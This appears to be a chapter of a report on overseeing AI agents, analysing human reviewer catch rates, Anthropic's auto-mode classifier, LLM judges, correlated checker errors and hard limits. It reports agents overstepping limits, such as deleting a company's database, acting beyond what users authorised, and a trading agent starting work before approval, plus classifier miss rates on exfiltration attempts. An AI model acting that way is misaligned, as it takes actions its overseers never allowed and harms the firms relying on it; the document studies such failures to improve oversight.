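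The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point could easily be chance. Recruiters with the 75% AI did clearly better only on a 10-point scale that accounted for their confidence, and that result was borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result for time. He also points out that the recruiters' instructions praised the two AIs in slightly different words, which may have affected how much the recruiters trusted them.

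Collins points out that the 85% AI would have been more accurate without recruiters. Recruiters followed about 74% of its recommendations, which suggests that for every 100 applications they corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes but overruled about 18 of its 85 right answers. This estimate is rough. The same calculation implies that recruiters with the 75% AI corrected 24 of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were 72% accurate on their own.

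The expected-loss formula counts only the errors that reviewers miss. A firm also loses when reviewers block correct work, such as a valid refund.

### When a lower catch rate offsets a better agent

If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as an agent improves, the firm benefits less from the improvement than the agent's success rate suggests. In the following illustration, the agent takes 250,000 actions a year and an employee reviews all of them.

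| Error rate | Catch rate | Residual error rate | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 2,500 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 250 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.35% | 875 |

If an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and the reviewer still catches 80% of errors, the rate of uncaught errors also falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. But if the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 30%, it falls only to 0.35%, or about threefold.

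The visual search experiment showed a similar pattern. In 1,000 searches, people would miss about 35 targets if half of the images contained one, and about three if 1% did. Making targets 50 times rarer made misses only about 12 times rarer.

The firm is still better off with the improved agent in both cases. The residual error rate rises only if the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the agent's error rate falls. This can happen after a small improvement. If the error rate fell from 5% to 2.5% while the share missed rose from 20% to 50%, the residual error rate would rise from 1% to 1.25%. It could not happen after a tenfold improvement, because the share missed can grow at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%.

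Review also becomes much less efficient. At the old error rate, the reviewer stopped one error in every 25 actions, which took 50 minutes at two minutes per action. With the better agent and the lower catch rate, the reviewer stops one error in about 670 actions, which takes about 22 hours.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of human approval with an automatic check. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before running commands. In auto mode, a separate AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

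A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The automatic check performed the same however long the session was.

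Anthropic also reports that the automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The other two numbers in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the automatic check both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automatic check alone. The testers added so little partly because they did worse on the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, refusing 6 of them (about 5%) compared with 15% of the rest. A firm can't multiply the miss rates of two checks to get their combined miss rate if both tend to miss the same commands.

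The study had so many testers that chance has little effect on the 13.6%, but it is less clear how well they represent people at work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a paid test could do real damage. An engineer might well check the same command more carefully if it targeted a live customer database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. People might catch even fewer subtle errors, such as a correct-looking payment to the wrong account.

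Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could a difference between testers. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, or how many testers were in each group.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automatic check the default on most subscriptions. The comparison leaves out how many safe commands the automatic check would have blocked, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a blog post about the study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but notes that the automatic check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

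Because of these limits, it is unwise to use 13.6% as the catch rate for a firm's own staff, but 90% isn't a reasonable guess either. Even if real engineers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve almost half.

### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model rated each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, 0 meant an easily reversed change to a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

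Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence avoids the experiment's artificial setting. But unlike the experiment's participants, these users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or more experience. Anthropic also examined only flagged sessions, not a random sample.

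The selection could even reverse the result. Suppose the safety system flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 400 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Manual mode would then have about six seriously harmful sessions per 10,000, and auto mode about ten. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions it flagged in each mode, so the figures can't show which mode causes less harm overall.

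Users may also review only some of the commands an agent runs under manual approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking them, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody saw. That harm would still count against manual approval as people use it, since tired users tend to turn off the approval prompts.

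### What people are asked to approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them, though it also says that most requests are probably for safe commands. The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention, because if 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. The testers' results are much better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known in those tests.

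Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, and describes something the user has an opinion about, while a permission request often interrupts other work and concerns a line of code whose purpose may be unclear.

This suggests that people pay more attention when a question is worth answering, but it doesn't show that they are better at catching errors in plans. A user may reject a good plan because they have changed their mind or want a simpler design. Zhu and Cai also warned that an approved plan can go wrong later. For example, a plan to "clean up the test database" may look sensible to a reviewer, but the agent may then delete the live database.

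### How developers review agents' work

Interviews with software developers help explain why people miss agents' mistakes even when they care about the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all used coding agents several times a week, and most had at least seven years' programming experience.

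The developers did much of their oversight before the agent began. They set limits on what it could do, wrote standing instructions, and worked out a plan with it. They split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. After the agent finished, they reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. One developer found that once an agent had gone wrong, correcting it seldom worked, so it was easier to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

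Developers found the finished code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One developer who wanted to make a small change, such as a different font size, had to spend a long time working out how the code was organised. Each correction also created more work, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program while making it, so someone had to read all the code again.

The developers dealt with this by taking shortcuts:

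- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's own summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But each shortcut leaves a particular kind of error uncaught. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and sometimes the agent wrote the tests too. An agent's summary leaves out any problem the agent missed. When developers trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, review is weakest where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier.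 He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

Some developers asked two agents the same question and felt more confident when the answers agreed. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two reviewers can miss many of the same ones, as Anthropic's testers and its automatic check did.

Developers also checked more when the stakes were higher. One developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as nobody later puts the prototype into service.

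The study can't show how many errors the developers caught, because it recorded what they said about their work and did not test them. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now work for much longer at a time, which gives people more to review and makes skimming more tempting.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

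Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that a reviewer who is good at the job today will get worse at it by doing it. This claim goes further than those of most critics of human oversight.

Their argument builds on Bainbridge's. A person who uses an agent has to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces more text than they can read, so they rely on quick judgments, such as whether an explanation sounds confident. Because they no longer do the agent's share of the work themselves, they lose track of its details, and over time they lose the skill to judge it. New employees may never acquire that skill.

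Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that the machines Bainbridge wrote about did not pose. Developers can use people's approvals to train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that write short, confident summaries over agents that point out problems. Reviewers would then approve the next version's work more readily, even though it would be harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't show that it has happened with any agent.

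The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. There is good reason to believe that attention declines during a session and that unused skills fade. But the paper is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence about AI comes from self-reports and from studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured whether the same reviewers catch fewer mistakes after a year of overseeing agents. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data took place within single sessions, so a night's sleep might reverse it, but lost skill would be harder to regain.

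Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real and shows that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

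Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by explaining what the agent is doing. Such tools can help, but an explanation may be wrong, and a tired person may not read it. Better software also can't give that person a break or remove their target for the number of cases they close.

One objection to human oversight is that agents will become trustworthy enough not to need it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety rules require human oversight now. The objection still has some support, because if an agent makes a tenth as many errors, fewer go uncaught even if the reviewer becomes much less attentive. Whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends on how severe they are.

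### Ways to improve review

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies in six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's |
| Choice of decisions | The agent groups related actions so that a person can review them together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The firm checks whether review times fall while approvals stay constant |
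| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and change tasks |
| Job design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work |

Some of these are old ideas. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might require the most spending on training, because their operators would get so little practice on the job. If the same is true of agents, a firm that buys one to save on staff may lose some of those savings to training.

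Asking reviewers to slow down or work in pairs may help less than a manager would hope. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to help people find rare targets, including forced delays and a second searcher. The only one that worked was short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

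Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that timing people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to game the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the firm flags decisions made in under 10 seconds can wait 11 seconds before clicking.

One suggestion is to plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers notice them, but this may not make reviewers more vigilant. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases did not help readers find more cancers than having two people read each scan. Bainbridge warned that if designers artificially made a computer fail more often, operators would stop trusting it.

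Planted errors are more useful for measuring the catch rate, which a firm otherwise has to guess. If reviewers stop 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted errors must be harmless if someone approves them, as in Anthropic's test, and they should resemble the errors that worry the firm most.

Planted errors also need to be rare. Reviewers who encounter errors more often than usual may catch a larger share of them, and the test would then overstate how well they normally do. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 20,000 actions. Planting another 100 would double the error rate. Planting one in every 2,000 actions would raise it by only 10%, but the firm would need 200,000 actions to plant 100.

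If fatigue is the main problem, asking people to review fewer actions should help more than asking them to concentrate harder. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its testers' poor results. That advice makes sense only if these reviews are rare enough that users can give each one more attention than the testers gave a routine request.

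## Automatic checks and limits on what an agent can do

Software can take over part of the work that tired reviewers do badly. An automatic check, such as a program that compares each refund with company policy, stops actions that look wrong, which raises the catch rate. A limit, such as a $200 maximum per refund, restricts how much any action can do, whether or not the action is correct, which lowers the average loss per uncaught error.

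In the running example, an agent with a 99% success rate made 2.5 severe errors a year that cost $4 million each. Suppose a check catches 83% of them, and a limit caps the loss from any single error at $200,000.

| Protection | Uncaught severe errors a year | Chance of at least one | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 92% | $4 million | $10 million |
| Check only | 0.43 | 35% | $4 million | $1.7 million |
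| Limit only | 2.5 | 92% | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Both | 0.43 | 35% | $200,000 | $85,000 |

One error could still ruin a firm with $2 million in reserves if the firm used only the check. With only the limit, it would take ten errors in a year to ruin the firm, and the probability of that is about 0.03%.

### Tests, rules and second models

An automatic test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. Tests take little effort to run and are repeatable, but they can miss many errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), 39 coding agents produced 14,446 code changes that passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests rejected 18.6% of them.

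Rule-based validation checks fixed conditions, such as whether an account number exists or a recipient is on an approved list. These rules always give the same answer for the same input, and an auditor can read them, but they can't interpret ordinary language. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that in 15 of 16 false alarms from such rules on one benchmark, the user had approved the recipient in free text, which the approved list didn't take into account.

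A second AI model can read that text and judge whether a reply answers the question or whether a code change does what the user asked, but it also makes mistakes. Shen and colleagues gave Claude reviewers 90 code changes that had passed the original tests, of which 55 were wrong. At the highest effort setting tested, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the wrong changes and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. At low effort, it accepted 37 of the wrong changes. No combination of model and effort accepted fewer than 45% of the wrong changes.

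Some of those apparent misses may have been correct decisions, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stronger test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way, although the results are unfavorable to that approach.

Firms can combine fixed rules with risk scores from a model. The guard in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies fixed rules to clear cases and uses a model to score ambiguous ones for risk from 0 to 100. It sends actions that score above a chosen threshold to a person. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous actions but also sends people more harmless ones, so the firm has to decide whether it is worse to miss a dangerous action or to send a person a harmless one.

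### Anthropic's action classifier

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that decides which actions to allow or block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 how well it worked. Actions that only read files skip the classifier. Edits inside the user's project also skip it, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The classifier checks all other actions, including commands that delete data or contact outside services.

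It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first flagged. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't sway the decision.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
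| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The ordinary actions were 10,000 real ones from Anthropic's employees, and the overreaching ones were 52 real cases of an agent trying to go beyond what its user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%.

The 52 cases may also overstate how well the classifier works. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the first stage. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data and 11% of planted commands in the August comparison with human testers.

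In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not asked it to overwrite the change's history. People also find consent hard to judge. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether a user had authorised each of 106 changes by an agent, and they reached no clear majority for yes or no on 28 of them.

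By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Why most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but it applies to a very large number of harmless actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. A million actions then include 100 dangerous ones and 999,900 harmless ones. At Anthropic's measured rates, the results would be:

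| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| False alarms | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| Time to review all alarms, at two minutes each | 2,800 hours | 136 hours |

With both stages, only about one alarm in 49 is real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time, so reviewers can become careless, as people do with permission requests. Still, dangerous actions are about 200 times as common among the alarms as among all actions, so a reviewer can find far more of them in the same time by checking alarms than by checking actions at random.

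The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the agent errs. If one action in 100 were dangerous, about two thirds of the same classifier's alarms would be real.

Most alarms from Anthropic's classifier don't go to a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm then leads to one retry instead of interrupting someone.

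Cursor, the company behind the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, uses a similar system. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. They don't report how many dangerous actions it misses, so the low block rate could mean either that the agent rarely does anything dangerous or that the classifier rarely detects it. In one test that is easy to copy, they ran the same case repeatedly and treated mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign of unclear instructions.

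### Model judges at Meta

Many firms also use a model, called a judge, to grade conversations after they end. This is too late to prevent the first wrong answer, but it can reveal a repeated one before it reaches thousands of customers. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges that Meta uses for agents that answer customers for businesses.

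Luo and Gao compared how well a judge alone, a person alone, and a combination of the two could tell whether an agent had completed the customer's task. In the combination, the judge and the person graded each conversation separately. If they disagreed, a stronger reviewer saw both grades and the judge's reasoning, and made the decision. The first two columns below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Luo and Gao report.

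| Agent and reviewer | Uncompleted tasks caught | Completed tasks wrongly marked uncompleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, judge | 87% | 46% | 75.6% |
| Agent A, person | 65% | 27% | 67.9% |
| Agent A, combined | 85% | 23% | 82.1% |
| Agent B, judge | 78% | 31% | 75.0% |
| Agent B, person | 84% | 49% | 75.0% |
| Agent B, combined | 86% | 29% | 81.7% |

For agent A, the combination caught about as many uncompleted tasks as the judge alone, but with half the false alarms. For agent B, it also caught more than the judge. Part of the gain probably came from the stronger reviewer, who wasn't involved when the judge or the person worked alone. The samples also seem small, since agent A's percentages fit 78 conversations exactly. Luo and Gao give no margins of error.

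Luo and Gao audited a set of judges that had been in use for over a year. Measures of the individual parts had looked acceptable, but when they first tested the whole system against independently checked answers, it was no better than chance at detecting failures caused by the agent. They score this as the share of real failures flagged minus the share of other conversations wrongly flagged, so zero means chance. The score rose from −0.022 in the first audit to 0.55 after repeated audits and revisions.

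The study can't show which revisions helped, because the instructions, the judges and the training of human reviewers all changed during the same period. But without the audit, a firm would have kept relying on a check that caught almost nothing useful.

### Voting on every step

A firm can ask an agent the same question several times and take the most common answer, rather than check a single answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used this kind of voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move makes the solution incorrect.

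They gave each move to a separate model call, which received only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and has a single wrong rival, the winning answer is right with probability:

**1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)**

The table applies this to the whole puzzle for a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

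| Required lead | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | effectively 0 |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, completed every move without an error. Voting at least tripled the number of model calls, but the required lead grows only slowly as tasks get longer.

The method depends on small steps. The right answer must be more common than any single wrong one, because voting amplifies the model's most common answer. If the model gave the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes would cut the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%. Large steps also rarely produce matching answers. Two models that each write a 300-word reply to a customer will almost never write the same one, so the votes can't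 be counted unless another model decides which replies are equivalent.

A checkable answer, such as a disk number and a peg, avoids that problem. Voting would also work for reading the total from an invoice or choosing one of five complaint categories. It would not work for deciding how to handle an upset customer or for drawing up the plan, which Meyerson and colleagues supplied in advance. They report promising early experiments in which agents split up the task themselves, but only on multiplication.

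The votes also have to be fairly independent. With independent votes, the first two answers would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The researchers found many more such moves when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. In the final run they discarded both kinds, which made these shared errors less common. Even then, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

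### When checkers share blind spots

Asking different models seems a natural way to make errors independent. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both miss the same action 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9% of the time. If their misses correlate, the chance is higher. For a miss rate m and a correlation r:

**chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

| Correlation between misses | Both miss |
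|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% |
| 0.39 | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% |
| 1 | 17% |

At a correlation of 0.5, about 10 of every 100 dangerous actions get past both reviewers instead of 3. If either reviewer can block an action, adding the second could also raise the number of false alarms in the earlier example from 4,000 to nearly 8,000.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better reviewers may also be less independent.

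The 60% figure can't go into the formula, because it describes which wrong answer two models choose and not how often they are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of n judges is worth is roughly:

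**effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Because their votes were correlated, the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes by the same measure.

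A panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

These are tests of language and legal knowledge, so correlations may differ for payments or database commands. But *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows mathematically that a shared blind spot limits how reliable a chain of checkers can be. If every checker misses the same 10% of errors, a chain of a hundred checkers also misses them.

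Choosing less similar models helps a little. Li and colleagues improved small panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes. A larger gain should come from a check that uses different information. A second model may misread a request in the same way as the first, but a rule that compares the payee's account with last month's invoices doesn't depend on the request.

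### Hard limits

Limits work best when the agent cannot override them. A hard limit is a rule in software outside the agent that blocks an action whatever the agent or its user decides. Hard limits stopped $248 billion of Citigroup's mistaken order, whereas SaaStr's code freeze was only an instruction written in capital letters.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested an agent that develops trading strategies. The agent could wait for approval of its plan or save some time by starting to build a dataset before approval. It started early in 22 of 30 runs. When software outside the agent enforced the approval requirement, it blocked all 22 early requests and allowed two properly authorised ones.

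Many rules are hard to enforce with automatic controls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that people write in Claude Code's instruction files. By an automatic count, the program's built-in controls could enforce only 16.6% of them, and human reviewers' labels suggest the true share is lower. The controls can block a particular command, file or website, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains.

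Common limits contain different errors:

| Limit | What it contains | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Unwanted changes to records | The agent can still report a wrong figure or disclose what it reads |
| Test copy of a system | Damage while the agent works | The copy differs from the live system, or the agent can reach both |
| Cap on each payment or order | One very large action | Many harmful actions that each stay under the cap |
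| Delayed execution | Errors that someone notices in time | Nobody looks, or the action can't wait |
| Staged release | Faults that soon show up in a small group | Rare or slow faults |
| Backup | Lost or damaged data | The same command deletes the backup |
| Stop switch | Errors that repeat | One fast action, or work left half finished |

Restricting an agent's access too much stops it from doing its job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested programs that predict which permissions each task needs. One program withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Another did so in 11%, but gave agents more unnecessary access. Test copies have a similar drawback. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but laborious, because someone has to set up each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

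### How much a cap leaves exposed

A cap on each action limits the total loss only if the number of actions is also limited. Shen and colleagues set a $4 spending cap on each of their 810 code reviews. No review reached the cap, and the reviews cost about $33 in total. The caps would have allowed $3,240.

Suppose an agent misreads a policy and issues $150 refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them. A $200 cap per refund wouldn't block any of them. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop the refunds, but they would resume the next morning. If staff check the accounts every five working days, the firm can lose about $25,000 before anyone notices. Ten agents with the same instructions and separate limits could lose about $250,000.

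**largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices × number of agents with their own limit**

The firm could set one daily limit for all ten agents combined, but that may block proper refunds on a busy day. Or it could check the accounts every day, which takes staff time. A cap also has to block actions that exceed it, which Knight Capital's $2 million account limit did not do.

### Buying time

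Delayed execution holds an action for a set period so that someone can cancel it. Its value depends on how quickly the firm discovers errors. If staff or customers notice 20% of wrong payments within an hour and 60% within a day, a one-day delay lets the firm cancel 60% of them at no loss. A ten-minute delay would prevent very few. Some actions can't wait, such as a trade at the current price or a block on a stolen card.

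Staged release limits how many people an error reaches. A firm that plans to email 40,000 customers can send the first 400 messages and wait for complaints. If every message contains the wrong price, stopping there spares the other 39,600 customers. But if the error affects one message in 1,000, there is only a 33% chance that the first 400 include an affected message. The full mailing would include about 40.

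An automatic stop switch needs a sign that something is wrong. Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This stops an agent that keeps trying to do something the classifier recognises as dangerous. Harmful actions that the classifier allows don't count towards either total, so they don't trigger the stop. False alarms can also stop a harmless session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 ordinary actions.

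### Reversibility by design

A firm can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible before it gives the agent access. For example, the system can hide a customer's record and keep it for 30 days instead of erasing it. A booking system can treat a cancellation and the replacement booking as one transaction, so both take effect or neither does.

Backups should be out of the agent's reach, unlike PocketOS's, and they have to go back to before the error. Suppose a firm backs up its data every midnight, an agent corrupts prices at 5 p.m. on Monday, and staff notice at noon on Tuesday. The latest backup already contains the wrong prices. Restoring the one from the start of Monday removes the error but also loses 36 hours of orders, unless the firm can restore the prices alone.

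Some effects, such as disclosing a customer's medical details, cannot be undone however the system is designed. The firm can still let the agent draft a message containing such details without letting it send the message.

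## Deciding which actions a person must review

A human check takes time whether or not it finds an error. A firm that cannot review everything has to choose the actions where the benefit of a review is likely to outweigh the time it takes.

### The review rule

By the expected-loss formula, an unchecked action costs e × L on average, its error rate times the loss per uncaught error. A review with catch rate d prevents a share d of that loss, but the check itself costs c. The review pays for itself when:

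**e × d × L > c**

The break-even loss, the smallest worth guarding against, is therefore c / (e × d). A check that takes six minutes of an employee's time at $50 an hour costs $5. The table shows the break-even loss for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and for one who catches 13.6%, the share Anthropic's testers caught.

| Error rate | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
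| 1% | $625 | about $3,700 |
| 0.1% | $6,250 | about $36,800 |
| 0.01% | $62,500 | about $368,000 |

L is what the firm would lose, which may be much less than the value of the action. If the bank usually recovers most of a misdirected $10,000 payment, L might be $1,000. Reviewers also block some correct work, which raises the threshold. If they stop 2% of correct actions and each stop costs $50 in delay and apologies, the total cost of a check is about $6, and the first figure in the table rises from $625 to about $750.

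A high threshold can mean that the agent is reliable or that the reviewer is poor, and only the first is a reason to let the agent act alone. Suppose an error would cost $10,000 and the agent errs 1% of the time, so each unreviewed action has an expected loss of $100. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, the expected loss plus the cost of the check is about $91, so review is worthwhile under the rule. But if an employee could do the task for $40 with an error rate of 0.2%, the total would be $60, and the firm would do better to use the employee. If the reviewer caught 80% of errors, the agent would be the cheapest option at $25, including the check.

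### Why small refunds come before large trades

The rule also gives the error rate below which review is no longer worthwhile. If a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, that rate is 3.1% for a $200 refund. For a trade that could lose $1 million, the same review is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 0.000625%, or one error in 160,000. An agent just reliable enough to issue refunds without review would have to make errors 5,000 times less often before the firm stopped reviewing its trades.

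The firm also has to know that the agent is that reliable. By the 3/n rule, about 95 error-free trials would show that the agent is good enough for the refunds, but it would take about 480,000 to show the same for the trades. A small firm could collect enough refund trials in a week, but it might never collect enough for the trades.

A firm that reviews only large transactions misses actions beyond the agent's authority, such as deleting a database while processing a $20 refund. L should reflect everything the agent can access during the task, so a firm that wants to exempt small refunds from review first has to restrict that access.

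### Losses that a firm could not survive

Because the rule compares averages, it can leave a firm exposed to a loss that would ruin it. The firm in the earlier example had $2 million in reserves and an agent with a 99.9% success rate, but each action had a one in a million chance of an error costing $4 million. The expected loss is about $4 per action. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would save $3.20 of that, but each review costs $5. Under the rule, the firm would not review these actions and would still have a 22% chance of failing within a year.

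A stricter rule starts from the chance of ruin that the owners will accept:

**N × (rate of ruinous errors) × (1 − d) ≤ acceptable yearly chance of ruin**

With 250,000 actions a year, the firm should expect 0.25 ruinous errors. If the owners accept a 1% chance of ruin, their checks have to catch at least 96% of those errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of them would leave about a 5% chance of ruin. Reviewing every action would also cost $1.25 million, most of the $1.5 million that the agent saves.

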